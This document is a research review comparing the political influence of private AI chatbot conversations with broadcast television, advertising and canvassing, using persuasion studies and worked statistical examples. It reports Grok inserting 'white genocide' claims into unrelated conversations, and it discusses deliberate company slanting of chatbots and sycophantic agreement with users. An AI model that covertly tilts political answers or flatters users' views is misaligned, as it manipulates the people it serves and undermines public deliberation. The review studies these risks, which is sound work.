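# Political influence of private AI conversations compared with broadcast media

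## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, including political ones such as what a ballot measure would do, whether a tax plan adds up, or whom to vote for. These conversations are private in that each has one user, and nobody else sees the answer unless the user or the company that runs the chatbot shares it. Broadcast media, such as television and radio, send the same message publicly to a large audience at once, so others can see it and reply. When the same few models answer a million people, it is not obvious that their private answers have less political influence than a broadcast to an audience of that size.

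Suppose a million people see a television advertisement against a proposed rent cap on the same evening. They all hear the same words. The cap's supporters hear them too, and within days they can buy their own advertisement or ask a newspaper to check the figures. Now suppose a million people, over several weeks, each ask a chatbot whether the rent cap is a good idea. The answers are worded differently because the questions differed. The cap's supporters see almost none of them and would not know what to rebut. But each person who asked wanted to know something, and may well have asked a second question to test the first answer.

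The comparison that matters is between the aggregate influence of a million private AI conversations and that of a broadcast to a million people. Aggregate influence is the change in a whole population's opinions or votes, as opposed to the change in one person's.

### The case that private answers matter less

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), by Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, and Sacha Altay, makes the fullest case that commentators have overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. Most of their reasons predate AI. Voters already have party loyalties, often formed early in life, and group identities and interests that a single message seldom outweighs. New information tends to change people's views only slightly, and the change rarely lasts. People also choose whom to listen to. Simon and Altay consider a chatbot that gives a false or one-sided answer not so different from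 a friend or colleague who does the same, which people cope with every day.

Much of that paper concerns fake videos, floods of misinformation and targeted campaign messages, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to chatbots that people choose to consult, although its argument about attention does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI systems can persuade and calls this the "easy" part. He thinks the difficult part is getting someone's attention. A television advertisement interrupts people who would never have looked for it, whereas a chatbot mostly responds when someone asks it a question.

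*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) divides persuasion into two conditions, receiving a persuasive message and then accepting it. An experiment that pays people to discuss politics with a chatbot guarantees that they receive the message, which daily life does not. People who bring up politics unprompted are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds are usually the hardest to change.

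A company that deliberately tilted its chatbot, though, would face two obstacles, according to Velez and colleagues. Users who noticed might go elsewhere, and outsiders could catch the change by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly, because any tilt has to show up in its answers. *Hey AI, who should I vote for this year?* (Abazorius, 2026) describes the LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard that MIT researchers already use to track how popular chatbots respond to questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Such audits make chatbot answers less private than they first seem, although auditors see only the answers to their own questions, not those that real users received.

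Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finds no evidence of superhuman AI persuasion outside studies. It argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such a tool, its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects dramatic effects. It is a weaker argument against small effects, because an outside observer would miss a slight shift spread over many private conversations.

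### The case that they may matter more

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to a user's particular doubt, offer a relevant fact, and continue for as long as the user likes. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of two large experiments on such conversations, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the effect on a voter is not huge, but is substantially bigger than one would expect from traditional campaign advertisements. Rand is describing the effect of a conversation once it happens, while Simon's doubt is mainly about how often such conversations happen, so they could both be right.

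Trust is another reason for concern. Jones and Bergen, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), discuss the possibility that people who come to treat language models as assistants, colleagues or even romantic partners will seek their advice and defer to them. They also discuss the opposite possibility, that models add little to what advertisers and campaigners could already do. Jessica Brandt, who formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, worries that influence operations could benefit from people's trust in chatbots. When AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate, she argued in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that chatbots can give an influence operation a credibility that no social media post could match.

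Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, reasons that friends and partners probably influence people far more than mass messages do, and that the scarce resource in persuasion is personal time. AI can supply any amount of it, so it could have a very large effect without being more persuasive than a human. Simon and Altay draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They say couples tend to agree about politics mostly because people pick partners who already agree with them, and there is little sign that partners change each other's political views. A chatbot companion might likewise end up matching its user. Which view is right depends partly on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever is talking to it. A sycophantic model would harden the views people already have but do little to move a population toward one side.

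The number of conversations also matters. Burtell and Woodside wrote in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that persuasion usually spreads from person to person, and that a system able to persuade millions of people directly could change mass opinion in a short time. Anthropic raises a similar concern in the constitution it publishes for its model Claude, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. It reasons that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic offers this as a reason for caution and does not estimate the effect. The effect would not require intent, because a slant, meaning a consistent tilt of answers toward one political side, can get into a model by accident and then recur in every relevant conversation.

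Someone can also slant a chatbot's answers on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of users believe. It also illustrates the calmer view, because the insertions were so clumsy that the press soon reported them. Simon and Altay concede that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies, but they expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about those subtlest attempts and about accidental slants.

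### Five quantities

Most of this disagreement comes down to five quantities, which the writers above estimate differently or leave out.

Reach is the number of people who receive a message. For an advertisement, this is the audience. For a chatbot, it is the number of people who have a conversation in which the political matter comes up, not the total number of users, most of whom may be asking about recipes or spreadsheets. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political content online, argues that researchers have neglected reach. Its reason is that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

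The persuasion effect is how far a message moves people on average, measured as the difference between people who were due to get the message and otherwise similar people who were not. The comparison needs some care, because a person who does not ask a chatbot about the rent cap may still read about it on a news site or ask a sister.

How long a change of opinion lasts matters because a shift in March that reverses by June does not affect a vote in November. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that academics and pundits generally assume that the effect of a single exposure to partisan media fades quickly and that the effects of repeated exposures accumulate. If both assumptions hold for chatbots, a chatbot is likely to have a more lasting influence on someone who consults it every week than on someone who asked it once.

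The effect on a vote depends on whether people's opinions move in the same direction. If half of the rent-cap answers push people toward the cap and half push them away equally hard, many people may change their minds without changing the result. An advertisement is designed to push one way, though the other side's advertisement pushes back. Answers from one slanted model would push the same way with less to oppose them. Personalization, the adjustment of answers to what a chatbot remembers or infers about its user, could make them push in different directions again. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against whatever view each participant already held, so some participants heard the case for a policy and others the case against it. An effect measured this way is movement toward the side the chatbot argued, which would not by itself shift an electorate toward either side.

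The last question is whether the message changes what people think other people believe. Someone who watches a televised debate knows that the neighbours saw it too, and can act on that, for example by joining a protest or deserting a candidate who now looks beaten. Political scientists call this common knowledge. A private AI answer informs its reader without revealing what anyone else has heard. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts attempts to create or reshape common knowledge as a separate form of persuasion. The first four quantities can be roughly multiplied together, but this one does not fit into the product, and an estimate that omits it may understate the influence of broadcasting.

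### How researchers measure a change of opinion

An invented example can explain nearly all the statistics needed to understand the evidence. A city is about to vote on a new tram line, and researchers recruit 20,000 of its voters. A computer randomly assigns half of them to use a chatbot instructed to favour the tram, and the other half to use the same chatbot without that instruction.

Assigning people by coin toss is called randomization, and it lets the researchers draw conclusions about cause. People who choose to ask chatbots about politics differ from people who don't, in ways that no survey fully captures. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the instructions.

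Shortly before the vote, 53% of the first group and 50% of the second say they will vote for the tram. The gap is 3 percentage points, which is a 6% relative increase in support, since 3 is 6% of 50. Two groups of voters would differ a little by chance even if the researchers treated them identically. With 10,000 people in each group, the conventional 95% margin of error on this gap is about 1.4 points in either direction, so the effect is clearly not zero. With only 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the same gap would be compatible with no effect. A small study that detects no effect may therefore be only weak evidence that there is none.

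The researchers also ask everyone to rate the tram from 0 to 100. The averages are 52 and 50. Whether a 2-point difference is large depends on how widely the ratings vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 2 divided by 25, or 0.08 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way lets one compare studies that asked their questions differently. For example, a shift of 0.1 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25 is also an effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

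A change in attitude changes a vote only if it moves someone across the line between opposing and supporting a proposal, so points of attitude can't be read as points of vote share. Someone whose rating goes from 80 to 85 votes as before. On a bell curve with the city evenly split, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations changes about 3 votes in 100, as in the example. If nine voters in ten already favoured the tram, the same shift would change fewer than 2 in 100. Researchers who want to talk about votes have to decide where the line falls. Velez and colleagues, for instance, counted support for a proposal as a hypothetical vote in favour, and neutral or opposed answers as votes against.

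Now suppose that only half of the first group ever asked the chatbot about the tram. The 3 points are an average over all 10,000 people in that group, including the 5,000 who never got the pitch. This average is the intent-to-treat effect, and it measures what happens when a company changes its chatbot. Dropping the 5,000 would make the two groups no longer comparable, because people who ask about trams probably care about them, and the comparison group would still include everyone who doesn't. But if the instructions made no difference to people who never asked, and nobody in the second group heard the pitch, then the whole effect came from half of the first group. Researchers can then divide the 3 points by one half to get the average effect on people who got the pitch, which is 6 points.

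A month later the researchers ask for the ratings again, and the gap has shrunk from 2 points to half a point. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains, in this case one quarter.

The example is a field experiment because the voters went about their lives and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. In a survey experiment, the researchers would have paid all 10,000 voters to discuss the tram with it. Nearly all of them would then have received the message. If those with no interest in trams were as easy to persuade as the others, the intent-to-treat effect would have been about 6 points rather than 3, even with the same chatbot in the same city.

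## What broadcast media have been measured to do

Researchers' estimates of television's political influence vary widely. Seeing one more campaign advertisement has little effect on the average viewer. Three weeks of advertising shifted Texas voters by almost 5 points, but the effect had disappeared a week later. A cable news channel shifted presidential votes by less than a point in its early years and, according to one model, by about 6 points in 2008. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different amounts of viewing and measured its effects after different lengths of time.

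### One more advertisement

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran essentially the same experiment 59 times during the 2016 American presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. Then they asked everyone to rate the candidates and say how they would vote. They tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people.

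On average, an advertisement moved the rating of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, but this estimate is much less precise, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The true average effect on votes could therefore be zero, or it could be 2 points, which would be large for a thirty-second television advertisement.

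Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) mainly tested the old suspicion that small average effects conceal large effects on particular people that cancel each other out. They compared attack advertisements with positive ones, candidates with outside groups, the primaries with the general election, battleground states with other states, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. The effects were similarly small nearly everywhere. Some single weeks produced striking results, from almost −0.5 points to +0.43 (as corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which changes none of the conclusions), but samples of this size produce such results by chance. Publishing only those weeks would have suggested differences between advertisements that the full results don't support.

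This finding casts some doubt on the idea that AI will persuade better because it can personalize its arguments. If advertisements work about equally well on everyone, matching them to audiences gains little. But a chatbot can also answer the objection a user has just typed, which no advertisement in the study could do.

The researchers surveyed people right after they had watched, and reweighted the completed responses to account for the 42% of people who started the survey but never finished it. They tested the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. They point out that small effects could still decide a close election if each further advertisement adds about as much as the one before.

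### How quickly the effect fades

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign to follow the effect of advertisements over time. In 18 media markets (areas served by the same local stations), the start date and number of Perry's television advertisements were set at random. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio in this way, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day without mentioning the advertisements. The results are intent-to-treat effects, meaning they average over voters who had seen the advertisements and voters who hadn't.

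Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television advertisements aired, but their effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio had no significant effect at any time. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, calculates that a 5-point shift in Texas amounts to 700,000 voters at less than $5 each, but notes that little of that gain may remain a week or two later. The 4.73 points probably overstate the effect of advertising in a hard-fought race, because Perry's campaign ran these advertisements many months before the general election, when they had much less competition on air.

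*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how quickly the effect of advertising fades by matching records of what aired in each media market to surveys of residents. In the 2000 presidential race, the effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the effect was larger at first, but its half-life was only one or two days. After a week, a four-day half-life leaves about 30% of the effect, a two-day half-life about 9%, and a one-day half-life less than 1%, which fits the Texas result well.

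In the presidential race, a small part of the effect remained after six weeks. Hill and colleagues attribute this mix of decay and persistence to two ways of forming an opinion. Some people expect to judge a candidate, so they update their opinion with each message and keep that opinion after forgetting the message. Most viewers instead form an opinion when a pollster calls, using whatever they remember, which usually no longer includes last week's advertisement.

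Advertisements about issues seem to lose their effect as fast as advertisements about candidates, even though voters in most candidate races also have party labels to go by. In an experiment reported in *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or about protecting transgender people from discrimination. Three of the four advertisements barely changed opinions, although voters remembered seeing them. The fourth changed opinions, but its effect faded within one day.

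The effect of a chatbot's answer may not fade as fast as that of a broadcast ad. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, had people read one of five opinion pieces and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale, which lasted at least a month. These were survey experiments, so they measure the effect on people who actually read the article. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a rent cap is a good idea will probably read the answer and is already trying to form an opinion, so in both respects the answer is closer to an op-ed than to a thirty-second ad.

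### Advertising and actual votes

If the effect of political advertising faded completely within days, campaigns would be wasting most of their money. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, looked for an effect on actual votes. American rules assign each county to one media market, and campaigns buy airtime for whole markets. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, are rural neighbours with about 22,000 people each, but they belong to different markets. Their residents see different numbers of advertisements because campaigns plan for the larger population of each market, so the difference between the two counties is nearly random.

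Spenkuch and Toniatti compared many such pairs of neighbouring counties across the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections. They estimate that when the average resident saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a point. That is around a quarter of a point of vote share, or roughly 0.02 points of margin per advertisement. The method depends on the neighbouring counties being alike in everything else that matters, and they found that measurable traits explained almost none of the difference in advertising. Most border counties are not big cities, though, and city voters may respond differently.

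In the same study, much of the gain came from a change in who voted. Total turnout stayed the same, but the balance of Democrats and Republicans among voters shifted. The paper suggests this may be why campaigns advertise so heavily even though changes of opinion are brief. Later online advertising does not appear to have had a stronger effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to digital advertisements, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

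### A channel that stays on

Slanted news is available all year and isn't presented as a campaign message. After Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, local cable companies added it at different times, often because of when their parent company had signed a contract. DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). They found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained the channel than in towns that had not. Before the channel arrived, the towns that gained it had not been moving toward the Republicans any faster than the others.

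DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated the effect on viewers rather than whole towns. They calculated a persuasion rate, which here is the share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox News convinced to vote Republican. The rate was 3 to 8% when they counted anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer, and 11 to 28% when they counted only people whose viewing diary showed at least one full half-hour. The second range is higher because the same number of votes is divided among fewer viewers. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated the persuasion rate of campaign advertising at 0.01 to 1.1%.

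The Fox estimate has since come down. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News actually had it. With better data, the same method gives 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu's method relies on channel numbers. People watch a channel more if its number is 25 than if it is 65, and cable companies mostly assigned numbers in the order that channels arrived. A moderately lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the number. The corresponding estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise. Fox News's channel number did not predict how a county had voted before Fox News existed, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different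 line-up, watched it.

They then modeled how people choose channels and how watching changes their politics, to estimate what would have happened without Fox News. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because more people were watching and the channel had moved further right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that effects of this size were larger than the two had expected. These estimates deserve more doubt than the other figures here, because the data show the effect of watching a few more minutes a week, and the model's assumptions are the only basis for extending that to the removal of a whole channel. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) supports the direction of the effect. It finds that Fox News moved Americans' ideology and party identity to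 the right between 2000 and 2020, and that this helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

Unlike the researchers above, Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, could decide who watched what, because they paid viewers. They recruited regular Fox viewers who rarely watched CNN and, in September 2020, offered some of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 people got the offer and 459 did not, and that those who got it watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. This group learned things that Fox had not covered, and their attitudes became more moderate. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes the mechanism that Broockman and Kalla call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports or leaves out facts depending on whether they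 help its side.

The switchers stayed well to the right politically, and the changes faded as they returned to their old viewing habits, according to an analysis reported by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. The researchers had not told them to stop watching Fox. With groups this small, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 7 percentage points before any statistical adjustment, so the experiment could detect large changes in what people knew but not a shift in votes as small as the one DellaVigna and Kaplan found.

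### Why an advertisement and a channel give different answers

Part of the explanation is that a channel keeps renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects for as long as the flow continues. Suppose one evening of viewing moves someone by one unit and the effect halves every four days, so that 84% of it remains from one day to the next. By election day, someone who has watched every evening carries 1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + …, or about 6.3 units. Someone who watched only once, a month earlier, has less than 0.01 units left. This assumes that the tenth evening moves people as much as the first, which is generous, but the gap would be very large even with diminishing returns.

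People also spend far more time watching a channel than watching advertisements. Twenty-two thirty-second advertisements take 11 minutes, while 2.5 minutes of Fox a week adds up to over two hours in a year. The estimated shifts in vote share were about 0.25 points for the advertisements and 0.3 points for Fox, so the advertisements moved roughly ten times as many votes per minute watched. The comparison is crude, because advertisements cluster before elections and some of the Fox viewers had been watching for years. Still, it suggests that the channel's influence came from the amount of viewing rather than from any special power to persuade.

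Political advertisements and slanted channels also differ in how much opposition they face. The 22 advertisements in Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate are the number by which one side's advertisements exceed the other's. In most presidential races that surplus is small compared with the number of advertisements people see. Regular viewers of a slanted channel hear less of the other side while they watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if competing sources weaken a slant's effect.

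Slanted news evidently still persuades viewers who know about the slant. If viewers allowed for it in full, the Fox effect should have disappeared once the channel's politics were obvious, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found that it had not shrunk by 2004. Spenkuch and Toniatti expect viewers to discount biased sources, and therefore think slanted news ought to persuade better than advertising, provided that journalists are less biased than campaigns.

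### What a public message adds

The studies above treat an audience as separate individuals who each change their mind or don't. Michael Chwe, a political scientist at UCLA, argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that this leaves out much of the purpose of public events and broadcasts. Many actions are worthwhile only if enough other people take them too, and broadcasts supply the common knowledge that makes people willing to act.

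Suppose, for example, that a resident gains 1 from joining a march against a corrupt mayor if the square fills up, and loses 3 if it doesn't, because the police can easily deal with a small crowd. If *p* is the probability the resident gives to a full square, joining makes sense when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 3, or *p* is above 75%. A private message can convince every resident that the mayor is corrupt without raising anybody's *p*, since each may believe that few others have heard. In that case, they all stay at home. If television broadcasts the same evidence, each resident knows that the others have seen it. Each also knows that the others know this, which matters because the others are doing the same calculation.

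Chwe finds signs of this in commercial advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, and people would rather buy a computer if others are buying it too. Companies that sell such products favour the most popular programmes and pay more per viewer to advertise on them. If advertising worked on each viewer separately, ten small audiences would be worth as much as one large audience with the same total number of viewers.

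Eric Arias ran a field experiment in a rural Mexican community using a radio soap opera that challenged the acceptance of violence against women (*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, 2019). Some residents heard it privately, and others heard it in settings where they could tell that their neighbours were hearing it too. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes, but shared listening led people to reject the violence more firmly. Both groups heard the same programme, which suggests that the difference came from what listeners learned about each other.

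This is the most direct evidence that publicity itself matters, but it comes from one small community, and failing to detect an effect of private listening there is only weak evidence that it has none. Common knowledge is also most likely to matter for norms, such as those about violence, since people often follow a norm because they think everyone else does. But ratings of a presidential candidate can change without it. Coppock and colleagues' participants watched advertisements alone, in an online survey, and their ratings still changed slightly.

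Broadcasters also influence which subjects people consider important, an effect known as agenda-setting. For *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited television newscasts to show some participants more stories about a particular problem, and those participants came to rate it as more serious. Hill and colleagues mention the book as an exception to the usual rapid decay, because one of its experiments still found an effect a week later. Outside the laboratory, being public strengthens agenda-setting. When the evening news leads with crime, politicians have to talk about it, and the news then reports what they say.

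### Which of these effects a chatbot could reproduce

A slanted chatbot would be more like a slanted channel than like an advertisement. It is available all year, people turn to it for information, and it can mislead by leaving facts out. Whether it builds up a lasting effect as a channel does depends on how often users discuss politics with it. With a half-life of four days, the accumulated effect would be 6.3 units for someone who discusses politics with it daily, as in the earlier example, and would average about 0.2 units for someone who does so monthly. The monthly user would retain much more if the effect of an answer lasts as long as that of an op-ed.

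A chatbot's audience may be easier to persuade than a news channel's. In 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else, so the channel often reached people who already voted Republican. People mostly choose a chatbot for reasons unrelated to party. Chatbots still face the problem of attention that Simon raised, but their disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds, because few people watch much television news either. *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms* (Kim and Carlson, 2026) found that direct engagement with Fox News in April 2022 was limited and highly concentrated on every platform studied.

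Opponents could not reply to particular answers in private AI conversations because they would not see them. The evidence on Fox News suggests that this advantage is limited, since the channel still moved votes even though its slant was obvious and rivals attacked it for years. Privacy would matter more where a reply works quickly, as when a newspaper shows that a claim about the rent cap is false.

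Common knowledge is much harder for a chatbot to reproduce. A user might believe a chatbot's claim that most of the neighbours are fed up with the mayor, and raise their estimate of *p*. But the user would not know whether the neighbours had heard the same, or whether they knew that anyone else had. This could change if people came to assume that everybody gets the same answer from the same model, or if a screenshot of an answer spread, making it a public message. For now, getting a large number of people to act together on a given day still requires a public channel.

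Agenda-setting falls in between. A user who asks about the rent cap has already chosen the subject, quite possibly because it was on the news. But if a user asks what the election is about, the model's answer supplies the subjects, and answers that regularly put crime before housing could shift what users worry about. They would not put the same pressure on politicians as news coverage does, because politicians would have no way of knowing what those users had read.

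## How long human one-on-one persuasion lasts

Researchers know more about door-to-door canvassing than about other private political conversations between people, because campaigns can randomize which voters their canvassers talk to. A canvasser who argues for a candidate shortly before a general election changes almost nobody's vote. But some ten-minute conversations about contested issues have shifted attitudes slightly for months.

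### Canvassing before an election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, 40 existing and nine new, on doorstep visits, phone calls, mail and advertisements in American campaigns. In the existing experiments, contact in the two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or roughly one voter in 800, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

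Few of those experiments had measured the effect of conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran the new ones with Working America, which canvasses voters door to door. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. Combined with the earlier studies, the new experiments gave an estimated effect of 0.58 points, plus or minus about 1.1, for a doorstep or phone conversation near a general election. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is zero, but the range also includes gains of more than 1.5 points, which could decide a close race.

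The effect of canvassing depended heavily on timing. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by about 6 points, but the gain had vanished when researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day. The same canvassing in the last weeks of the campaign had no effect, even when measured immediately afterward. Campaign mail and Rick Perry's television advertisements followed the same pattern.

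Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that canvassers persuade voters by giving them new information or reminding them of what they already know. By October, the news and both campaigns have done plenty of both, and the party label on the ballot settles the choice for most people. Contact works better when voters have no party labels to guide them. It moved votes on ballot measures by 3.2 points on average, even though those campaigns also contacted voters close to election day. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, contact from Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. By this logic, a chatbot's answer about a rent cap is more likely to change a vote than its answer about which party's candidate should be senator.

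In a few general elections, campaigns did persuade voters shortly before the vote, each time after unusually hard work to identify who was persuadable. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The letters corrected that belief and moved votes by about 4 points. In 2016, Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this yielded 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They caution that the late successes could be flukes, and few campaigns can afford such research. Users often tell a chatbot what they care about, so it can tailor its answers without a survey.

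The 49 experiments also cast some doubt on whether persuading people out of opponents' sight is an advantage. Opposing campaigns did not know which voters had been visited, so they could not aim replies at them. The visits still failed, probably because voters had already heard the other side elsewhere.

Each experiment measured one contact, so effects too small to detect might still add up over a whole campaign. Canvassing can also change who votes, as television advertising does. In North Carolina, Working America raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points.

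### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a longer conversation in which the canvasser listens without judging and both people share personal experiences. The first famous evidence for it was false. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser had changed attitudes for at least nine months, according to The Assembly. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, tried to repeat the study and found serious problems with it. LaCour admitted to falsifying some details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), and PBS reported that he said the original data had been destroyed. *Science* retracted the article in May 2015.

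The two students then ran their own experiment, which Broockman and Kalla (2016) describe in *Durably reducing transphobia*. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. Fearing a backlash, the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida group, sent canvassers to talk to voters, and Broockman and Kalla measured the effect. They invited 68,378 registered voters to a series of opinion surveys that looked unrelated to the canvassing, and randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded to a conversation about either transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. In June 2015, 56 canvassers talked to 501 of them at home.

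In the first kind of conversation, the canvasser told the voter they might have to vote on the new law, asked for their view, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. The canvasser then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences. At the end, the voter said whether and how the conversation had changed their mind.

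The conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the voters were still more accepting three months later. The evidence that the conversations increased support for the law is weaker. The first two surveys found no difference. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in the next survey, and then found a gain of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. An attack advertisement shown in that survey lowered support in both groups but did not close the gap between them. At three months the advertisement's effect had gone, and the gap was still 0.30 points. However, the gaps after the advertisement and at three months are statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which tests for an increase in support but not for a backfire.

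In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) repeated the approach on a larger scale, with 230 canvassers from organizations that had never tried it. The table compares these experiments with the one in Miami. The number of voters reached includes the comparison groups. The effects are averages over all the follow-up surveys and include people who opened the door or answered the phone but then declined to talk.

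| Study | Conversation | Voters reached | Effect on attitudes | Last follow-up | Share answering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla, Miami | Transgender people, at the door | 501 | 0.16 SD | 3 months | 77% |
| Kalla and Broockman, Tennessee and California | Unauthorized immigrants, at the door | 2,374 | 0.08 SD | about 4.5 months | 58% |
| Kalla and Broockman, four cities | Transgender people, at the door | 1,858 | 0.08 SD | 1 month | 53% |
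| Kalla and Broockman, same four cities | Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 0.04 SD | 1 month | 72% |

In the immigration experiment, voters in the comparison group strongly supported 29% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, and those assigned to the full conversation strongly supported 33%. The effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after four and a half months, so nearly three quarters of it remained. An effect of 0.08 is the size of the one in the tram example, about 3 votes in 100 if opinion is evenly split. The one-week and later estimates both have margins of error above 0.05, so much more of the effect may have faded, or none of it. Still, the result is very different from that of the interest-group television advertisements about the same two subjects, which had no lasting effect.

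The effects are small, and Kalla and Broockman say a campaign would need a very large number of such conversations to detectably change public opinion. Their canvassers reached about 30 voters each, and a chatbot company is not limited by staff in the same way.

### Which part of the conversation persuades

Some voters in the immigration experiment had a shorter conversation, with the same facts and arguments but no exchange of experiences. Its effect was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot that answers a political question with facts and arguments resembles this version more than the full one. But these voters hadn't asked for the arguments, and they talked for only about five minutes on average, so the result doesn't show that facts and arguments can never persuade.

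Kalla and Broockman originally attributed the success of the full version to the combination of stories and non-judgmental listening. *Listen for a change?*, a field experiment published in 2025, tested the two separately. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 people. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's impression of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

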